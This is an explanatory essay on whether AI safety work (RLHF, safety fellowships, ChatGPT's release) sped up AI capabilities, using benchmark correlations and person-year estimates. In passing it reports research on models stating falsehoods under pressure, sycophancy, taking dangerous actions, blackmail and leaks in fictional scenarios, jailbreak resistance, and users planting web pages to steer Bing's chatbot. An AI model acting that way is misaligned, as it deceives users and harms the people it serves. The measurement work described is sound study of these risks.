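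In early 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that soon became notorious for aggressive replies. The critic relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it for a few months with the next best method after RLHF. If the guess was right, the critic argued, a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, but 002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA didn't, even without RLHF. Bing's chatbot could also read search results, and some users tried to plant pages that would steer its replies.

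One participant guessed that RLHF does little to improve a chatbot's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, which could reconcile the two views. Tests of average accuracy would then miss most of RLHF's commercial value, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers.

Another participant thought ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was free and had a convenient chat window. In their view, a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompts would have impressed a journalist or investor just as much. Christiano also gave more weight to the form of the product than to RLHF, since OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers. But the two causes may not be entirely separate, because OpenAI might have hesitated to give everyone free access to a chatbot that behaved like Bing's.

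### Would others have developed RLHF anyway?

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He pointed out that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so Schulman's team would probably have used RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would remove a commercial obstacle. Anthropic was the only capabilities-focused laboratory besides OpenAI with its own RLHF process, and it had largely the same people. The critic would have found RLHF teams at unconnected organisations more convincing evidence.

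If others would soon have developed RLHF, the early work did both less harm and less good. One participant concluded that the work must have been neutral. Christiano disagreed, arguing that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. In his account, safety researchers developed RLHF before it mattered much commercially, which gave them a head start on harder problems, although most follow-up methods had to wait for larger models.

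Christiano's self-described wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps shortened timelines by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but outside the top ten.

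The critic's figures imply a speedup of 4 to 8 weeks, half of the 8 to 16 weeks that the critic attributed to ChatGPT's release. This is roughly ten times Christiano's estimate of a few days, partly because Christiano estimated only his own contribution and many other people worked on RLHF.

He also thought critics had a stronger argument against safety-minded researchers helping to train large language models than against RLHF. His estimate of a few days includes his own part in that training.

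### Checking research for side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed that safety researchers test their methods for side effects on capabilities. Researchers would measure how far a method advances a safety goal and how much it changes general abilities, such as recognising images or playing video games. A method clearly helps if the safety score rises while general abilities hardly change.

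Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, which warns people when a model's input is unlike its training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, so researchers can raise the safety score just by building a more accurate model. But some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model much more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to look for methods like these.

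RLHF looks doubtful by this standard. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them in tasks such as programming can make it more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. They also argue that making a model more accurate clearly advances capabilities, so safety researchers should focus on making it honest and well calibrated.

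Some safety researchers say they have to advance capabilities to study future dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers can work on plenty of neglected problems now, and that everyone else is already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and study the results.

Such tests would still miss much of the harm that critics blame on RLHF. If 003 was only modestly better than 002, RLHF might have passed, even though the critic believed it led to billions of dollars of new investment. A test on one model also can't show what other researchers will learn from a published method.

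### Do safety scores just follow capabilities?

Hendrycks later worked with Richard Ren and others on *Safetywashing*, which examined whether existing benchmarks can separate safety from capabilities. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put them on a common scale. They then combined each model's scores into one capabilities score:

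capabilities score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Here *b* is the model's result on a benchmark and *w* is the benchmark's weight. Ren and colleagues chose the weights by principal component analysis, which makes the score capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared the models' capabilities ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

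| What a high safety score means | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answers hard science questions (used in oversight research) | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treats groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
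| Resists prompts written to get around its safety training | Human jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Behaves ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a 0.8 correlation with capabilities tracks them as closely as many capabilities benchmarks track each other. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capabilities closely. The weaker correlations are less certain because, with 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

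A safety score's correlation with accuracy can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. RMS calibration error and the Brier score are both common measures of whether a model's confidence is justified, but the Brier score also improves when the model's answers are correct. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.96, compared with 0.20 for calibration error.

These correlations only compare finished models, so they don't show that safety research speeds up capabilities. But they make it easy to present capabilities research as safety work, so money meant for safety may pay for it. Ren and colleagues think companies present it this way for publicity and researchers do so to win grants. A rule that every method be tested on the same model would help, but Ren and colleagues found that researchers tend to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

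Newer benchmarks that measure behaviour also show little sign that safety improves with capabilities. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models knowingly state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy but at −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models in general quality but also among the most likely to take such actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most models of higher general quality.

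*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on knowledge tests with several kinds of behaviour. Models with more knowledge were better at completing ordinary tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between knowledge and resisting jailbreak prompts rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Chance could explain both changes, so about 20 models are too few to estimate these relationships precisely.

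They also found that the result can depend on the scoring formula. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. The official score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. A model that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models on the official score.

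Models from different companies often had similar knowledge scores but different safety scores. This suggests that a company can make its models safer without making them more capable, although the comparison doesn't show which methods achieve this.

### Reassurance

Safety scores that rise with capabilities can make a new model look safer than it is. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has presented results from one part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety. The benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison, and scores on it have a 0.77 correlation with capabilities.

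Real progress in safety could also persuade companies to release models too early. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika thought many companies still lacked credible safety efforts, but they wanted researchers to guard against a false sense of security in the future. Christiano doubted that withholding RLHF would have made companies more careful. He expected them to fix visible problems with cruder methods, or to adopt RLHF later, rather than look for a deeper solution.

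Microsoft released Bing's chatbot despite its obvious faults, which gives his view some support. But the critic thought RLHF had made it much easier to stop chatbots from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier ones. If that made companies willing to release chatbots, RLHF sped up AI partly by reassuring those companies.

### People who move to capabilities teams

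Safety programmes teach skills that capabilities teams also want. Kidd (2023) accepted in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that such programmes could add to excitement about AI and train people who end up advancing capabilities.

Surveys suggest that few people trained in safety research go on to work on capabilities. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and one of the 72 who responded (1.4%) worked on capabilities. Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied later. Counting them would raise the share to 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out other late replies. More than half of the alumni didn't respond. If 10% of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%. MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 but didn't report capabilities jobs separately.

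Other estimates are in a similar range. Someone who reviewed the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A person at MATS said its career records show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job, so capabilities jobs make up about 11% of the two groups combined.

Guesses differ on how many people could move to capabilities before a programme did more harm than good. The person at MATS guessed that about 100 new capabilities researchers would cancel out one new safety researcher, but thought that ten was also possible. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, a 2023 post, an organiser of university groups guessed that the number might be more than ten. A commenter suggested about 20, which they took to be the existing ratio between the two fields.

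These guesses are high because safety has so few people that each newcomer should make a larger difference. In one commenter's example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, so a programme that sends 500 people into each field improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. As with research projects, a better ratio doesn't guarantee that safety work finishes in time.

A programme with eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities does net harm only if one capabilities researcher does more harm than eight safety researchers do good. That seems unlikely for typical researchers, but the ratio depends on what counts as safety work. One commenter worried that much of this work only makes current models more reliable, which may speed up capabilities without helping to align far stronger models. If half of the eight did work that advanced capabilities, the programme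 would produce four safety researchers for every five capabilities researchers.

The surveys also can't show what alumni would have done without the programme. Some might have worked on capabilities anyway. Others may have joined capabilities teams because there were too few safety jobs. Several people who commented on the organiser's post knew of graduates who had done this or were applying for both kinds of job. Programmes that train people faster than safety organisations can hire them may therefore produce more capabilities researchers.

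The organiser thought that writing and recruitment by the alignment community had sped up capabilities significantly, perhaps more than they had helped alignment. But by 2023 AI was already attracting so much attention that another student group could hardly add to it.

### Few researchers, but important obstacles

Christiano expects the side effects of safety research to be a small part of overall AI progress. Safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up capabilities, and each additional person in AI research adds less than the one before. He made this argument in early 2023, and it has weakened since, because safety's share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences has grown several times over.

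The critic objected that a few people can matter a great deal if they remove an obstacle holding everyone else up, as RLHF may have done for commercial chatbots. The critic recalled that Christiano had earlier doubted this, because companies would have put more people to work on RLHF if the lack of it had been holding them up. That reasoning assumes companies had noticed the opportunity, but Christiano explains ChatGPT's success by saying that people had overlooked how good language models already were.

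In a rough calculation, safety researchers could speed up capabilities more by removing one major obstacle than through their ordinary work. Suppose 2% of AI researchers work on safety, and each contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as other researchers do. They then account for about 0.2% of progress, which brings powerful AI forward by about a week over ten years. Suppose they also have a 1% chance each year of removing an obstacle that would otherwise have delayed everyone by six months. That brings powerful AI forward by another 18 days on average, more than twice the effect of their ordinary work, even though there is a 90% chance that they never remove such an obstacle.

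With numbers like these, checking the few projects that might remove a major obstacle to capabilities progress would prevent more harm than discouraging people from joining the field.

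## What is the result when numbers are put in?

A simple formula can put both effects of ChatGPT's release into one unit, a year of work by one safety researcher:

net gain = q × E − L × w/52

- *E* is the extra safety work that the release caused, in person-years.
- *q* is the value of that work compared with the same amount of work by existing researchers.
- *w* is the number of weeks by which the release brought dangerous AI closer, including any spillover from the extra safety work.
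- *L* is the number of researchers who would have been at work during the lost weeks.

The results are illustrative. Some inputs are the rough estimates discussed above, and others are assumptions.

### Gains and losses in person-years

The 2025 headcount included 136 more technical researchers than the 2022 growth curve predicted. If ChatGPT brought in all of them, and their number rose in a straight line from zero over three years, there were on average 68 extra researchers during that time. They would have done 68 × 3 = 204 person-years of work, so *E* is 204.

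The values for *w* are 4 weeks, the top of Christiano's range for the effect of the release; 16 weeks, the top of the range given by Oliver Habryka, the critic in the 2023 discussion; and 26 weeks (half a year), which is longer than either of them expected.

*L* depends on when the lost weeks fall. About 300 people did technical safety research in 2022. For the last weeks before dangerous AI, the calculation assumes 2,000 researchers, which the field would reach around 2031 if it kept growing by 26% a year.

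Losing four early weeks then removes 300 × 4/52 ≈ 23 person-years, and losing four late weeks removes 2,000 × 4/52 ≈ 154. A gain of 204 person-years is larger than either loss. If the newcomers' work is worth only half as much as that of existing researchers, the gain falls to 102, which is still larger than the early loss but smaller than the late one.

The release breaks even when w = 52 × q × E/L. In the table, the middle columns give the net gain in person-years.

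| Quality (*q*) | Weeks lost | *w* = 4 | *w* = 16 | *w* = 26 | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | early (*L* = 300) | +181 | +112 | +54 | 35 weeks |
| 0.5 | early (*L* = 300) | +79 | +10 | −48 | 18 weeks |
| 1 | late (*L* = 2,000) | +50 | −411 | −796 | 5.3 weeks |
| 0.5 | late (*L* = 2,000) | −52 | −513 | −898 | 2.7 weeks |

Christiano's range of 1 to 4 lost weeks and Habryka's range of 8 to 16 both give a net gain if the weeks are lost early, even if the newcomers are only half as good as everyone else. If the weeks are lost late and the newcomers are as good as everyone else, Christiano's range gives a net gain and Habryka's gives a net loss. The timing of the lost weeks therefore matters at least as much as whose estimate is right.

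The gain is very uncertain. Removing the duplicate entry for Apart Research lowers *E* to 144 and every break-even point by about 30%. If newcomers achieve a twentieth as much as existing researchers, the release breaks even at less than two early weeks or about two late days. On the other hand, *E* leaves out policy staff and the many academics missing from the headcount.

Spillover from the newcomers probably makes little difference. In the rough calculation above, all safety researchers together brought powerful AI forward by about 25 days over ten years. The 136 newcomers make up about a fifth of the field, so their share would add less than a week to *w*.

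### Double counting and later gains

Using *L* = 300 can count some of the gain twice. If the release moved everything forward together, including the later growth of the safety field, only early weeks are lost. But then some of the 136 extra researchers would have joined anyway, a little later, and the low value of *L* already accounts for them.

The overlap is small if *w* is small. A field that grows by 100 people a year and is four weeks ahead of schedule (*w* = 4) has about eight extra people at any time, which adds up to 23 person-years over three years. With *w* = 26, the overlap is 150 person-years, and the net gain of 54 in the table becomes a loss of 96. Correcting for the overlap lowers the break-even point for early weeks at full quality from 35 weeks to about 18.

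For late weeks, the table instead understates the benefit, because it compares weeks lost around 2031 with work done only up to 2025. If the 136 extra researchers stay in the field for another five years, they add 5 × 136 = 680 person-years. This raises *E* to 884 and the break-even point for late weeks from 5.3 weeks to 23, or to about 11 at half quality. At full quality, every value in Habryka's range then gives a net gain.

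This correction applies only if those researchers would otherwise have stayed out of the field. If GPT-4 or a later model would have persuaded someone to join in 2026 anyway, the release adds nothing through that person after that year. So anyone who expects the release to have taken away many late weeks needs to know whether it made the field permanently larger or only made it grow sooner.

### Serial work and AI labour

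The formula treats all research as parallel work. If serial work determines when alignment is finished, no value of *E* can make up for a lost week.

Someone unsure how much of the work is serial can compare the two possibilities by how much each changes the chance of success. In the example above, losing four weeks of serial work lowered that chance by about 0.4 percentage points. If this person thinks success is equally likely to depend on serial work or on parallel work, the release is worthwhile only if its net gain in the parallel case raises the chance of success by more than 0.4 points. If the lost weeks are early, the net gain is 181 person-years, so every 100 person-years must add at least 0.2 points. If they are late, the net gain is only 50 person-years, so every 100 must add about 0.8 points.

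AI systems that do research could also make the last weeks far more productive than the table assumes. If each of 2,000 researchers directed AI agents that did nine times as much work as the researcher, *L* would effectively be 20,000, and losing four weeks would mean losing about 1,500 person-years of work.

But the extra researchers would also direct agents. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's output so much in the final year that earlier work hardly matters. The 136 extra people then add 136 person-years times the multiplier, while each lost week removes 2,000/52 person-years times the same multiplier. The multiplier cancels out, so the release breaks even at about 3.5 lost weeks.

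This assumes that more people can direct more agents. If the agents' output depended only on the supply of chips, the extra researchers would add almost nothing in the final year, and even a short delay would be worth more than their work.

People still seem to matter for now. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August 2026, according to the company's own figures, reported by Fortune (2026). But people set the company's research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

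### Overall judgements from 2023

Most published judgments of the release don't use numbers like these, but many depend on the same assumptions. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called it "plausibly positive" to bring a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week. He assumed the loss of time was short and came early. Habryka expected a longer loss and considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leaders of the existing AI laboratories.

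OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for releasing AI systems step by step. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI that is generally smarter than people.) OpenAI thought that people and governments would adapt better to gradual change than to sudden change, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

*Sam Altman*, a forum post about the statement, quotes its most disputed passage, which is about how soon AGI comes and how fast the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much stronger systems is. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. They expected that if AGI came early, companies would coordinate more easily and there would be less of an overhang in computing power. The smaller overhang would slow the takeoff and leave more time for safety research on real systems.

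In terms of the formula, OpenAI was willing to give up early weeks to gain late ones. With 300 researchers at the start and 2,000 at the end, one late week is worth almost seven early ones. Losing six weeks in 2023 would therefore be a net gain if it added one week during the takeoff.

Several commenters on the forum post doubted that the trade would work. One thought ChatGPT's release had greatly intensified the race, which shortened timelines and made coordination harder. Another pointed out that Altman later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the computing power that OpenAI said it was worried about. A third replied that early AGI didn't seem to be OpenAI's actual strategy, because it had described delaying GPT-4 to avoid speeding up the race.

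The blogger Scott Alexander replied at greater length in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, describing AI companies as "burning" the time that alignment researchers had left. He illustrated this with forecasts from the website Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031. Twelve fewer years of work by 300 people would mean a loss of 3,600 person-years, almost 18 times the gain of 204. But the forecasts reflected all recent progress in AI, not only ChatGPT, and Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

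Alexander then reconstructed three arguments for moving fast:

- Careful companies should keep their lead now and spend it on safety just before AI becomes dangerous, when the extra time is worth most.
- If researchers discover the easy improvements early, later progress will depend on building larger computers. That is slow and conspicuous, so people will have longer to study systems that are only somewhat smarter than they are.
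- A frightening but limited accident would prompt governments to act, and it would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before.

All three arguments hold only if losing time now gains time later, the later time is much more valuable, and companies and governments use it well. Alexander doubted each of these. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months, so its lead was too small to save for later. Alignment researchers told him they already had more than enough to study in existing models. One of them thought the case for acceleration had been good five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Finally, the companies would have to give up profits just when their products were most valuable.

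He also thought that a policy of gradual release should include waiting for society and researchers to catch up after each new system. OpenAI was releasing systems only a few months apart.

Nate Soares had raised some of the same points with Altman before publication. In his notes on Altman's draft, reproduced in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, he wrote that if progress in capabilities stopped immediately, researchers would have many years of alignment work to catch up on, and that everyone would still die even if the ratio of alignment to capabilities were slightly better. OpenAI's final version added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, but Soares thought Altman hadn't really engaged with the disagreement. On his view, even a real net gain of 181 person-years could make no difference to the outcome.

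Others judged the release favourably because of what it taught the public. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who disclosed his financial interest in the company, told Altman in 2020 that releasing a product was a terrible idea, but he had changed his mind by November 2023. Achiam (2023) thought ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier service for software developers had done more good than harm because they had produced so much information about safety. He sees safety as a negotiation about acceptable risk among everyone affected, which requires people to know what is happening. On this view, public awareness is valuable even if it doesn't increase the number of researchers.

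Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), although he had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. He thought OpenAI's products were useful enough to attract attention and faulty enough to make the risks concrete. One participant replied that a later product would have frightened people just as much, with AI no further advanced, so the release's only real effect was the race. Another thought the rapid succession of ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 had itself caused the alarm. If the same products had appeared more slowly, people might have got used to each one before the next arrived.

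A participant in the same discussion explained part of the disagreement with two deliberately simple models. In one, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough. OpenAI's early products give researchers something to study without bringing AGI closer, so *w* is zero. In the other, AGI depends on a series of discoveries, and making any one of them earlier speeds up the rest. This participant thought the real world was closer to the second model, in which OpenAI's work was mostly harmful.

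### Later retrospectives

In 2026, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published *What just happened?*, a history of alignment researchers' role in the AI race. He calls ChatGPT's launch one of the events that sped up AI the most, and traces it to WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Some researchers had joined the WebGPT project because they expected a model that could look up facts to be more honest.

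Ngo also rejects the overhang argument. At different times, people concerned about safety have defended speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If all of these speed up, little is left to limit progress. Computing power was the most plausible remaining limit, but AI companies' spending on it has since become enormous. Many safety researchers also now take seriously the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself without more hardware. In the formula, giving up early weeks would then add no late ones.

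Yet Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world overall, because he doesn't think he can reliably work out effects on that scale. He compares arguments about small gains in safety to a plan to invest in a stock-market bubble and sell just before it bursts. Such a plan depends on what everyone else does, and people who benefit from it easily fool themselves.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that Ngo had left out the benefits. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, can help with tasks that have no clear score, and mostly don't do the damage they could. He thought alignment research probably deserved some of the credit, and that things could have turned out much worse. He agreed that the overhang arguments looked weak in retrospect. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this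 to luck.

Another reader asked for an estimate of how much the faster race had increased the risk, "using numbers instead of just vibes". Ngo had already said that he didn't trust anyone's judgement about such counterfactuals, including his own. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post, judges only the present situation. It concludes that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. That can't settle whether releasing ChatGPT helped, because it doesn't address what would have happened otherwise.

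### Governments and competition

Person-years leave out the effects that people on both sides consider most important. Government attention adds few technical researchers, but it could lead to rules that delay dangerous AI. If ChatGPT raised the chance of a one-year delay by 10 percentage points, it added an expected 5.2 weeks. With 2,000 researchers, those weeks are worth 200 person-years, almost as much as the total gain of 204. If competition between large companies instead made such a delay 10 percentage points less likely, as Habryka's concern about regulation suggests, the loss would be just as large.

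The timing of government attention also matters. One participant in a discussion about AI companies argued that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed policymakers' interest as well. Laws take time to pass once politicians are worried, so people who hope for more from regulation should regret an early alarm less. In a separate discussion, someone suggested that OpenAI could have released ChatGPT together with GPT-4, which would have slowed Google by a few months without weakening the public reaction. Another person replied that the public reaction would also have come a few months later.

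Competition can also reduce the value of existing safety research. If the technical field grew linearly from 300 to 600 people between 2022 and 2025, it did about 1,350 person-years of work. If companies in a hurry used 10% less of that work, the loss would be 135 person-years, or two-thirds of what the newcomers added.
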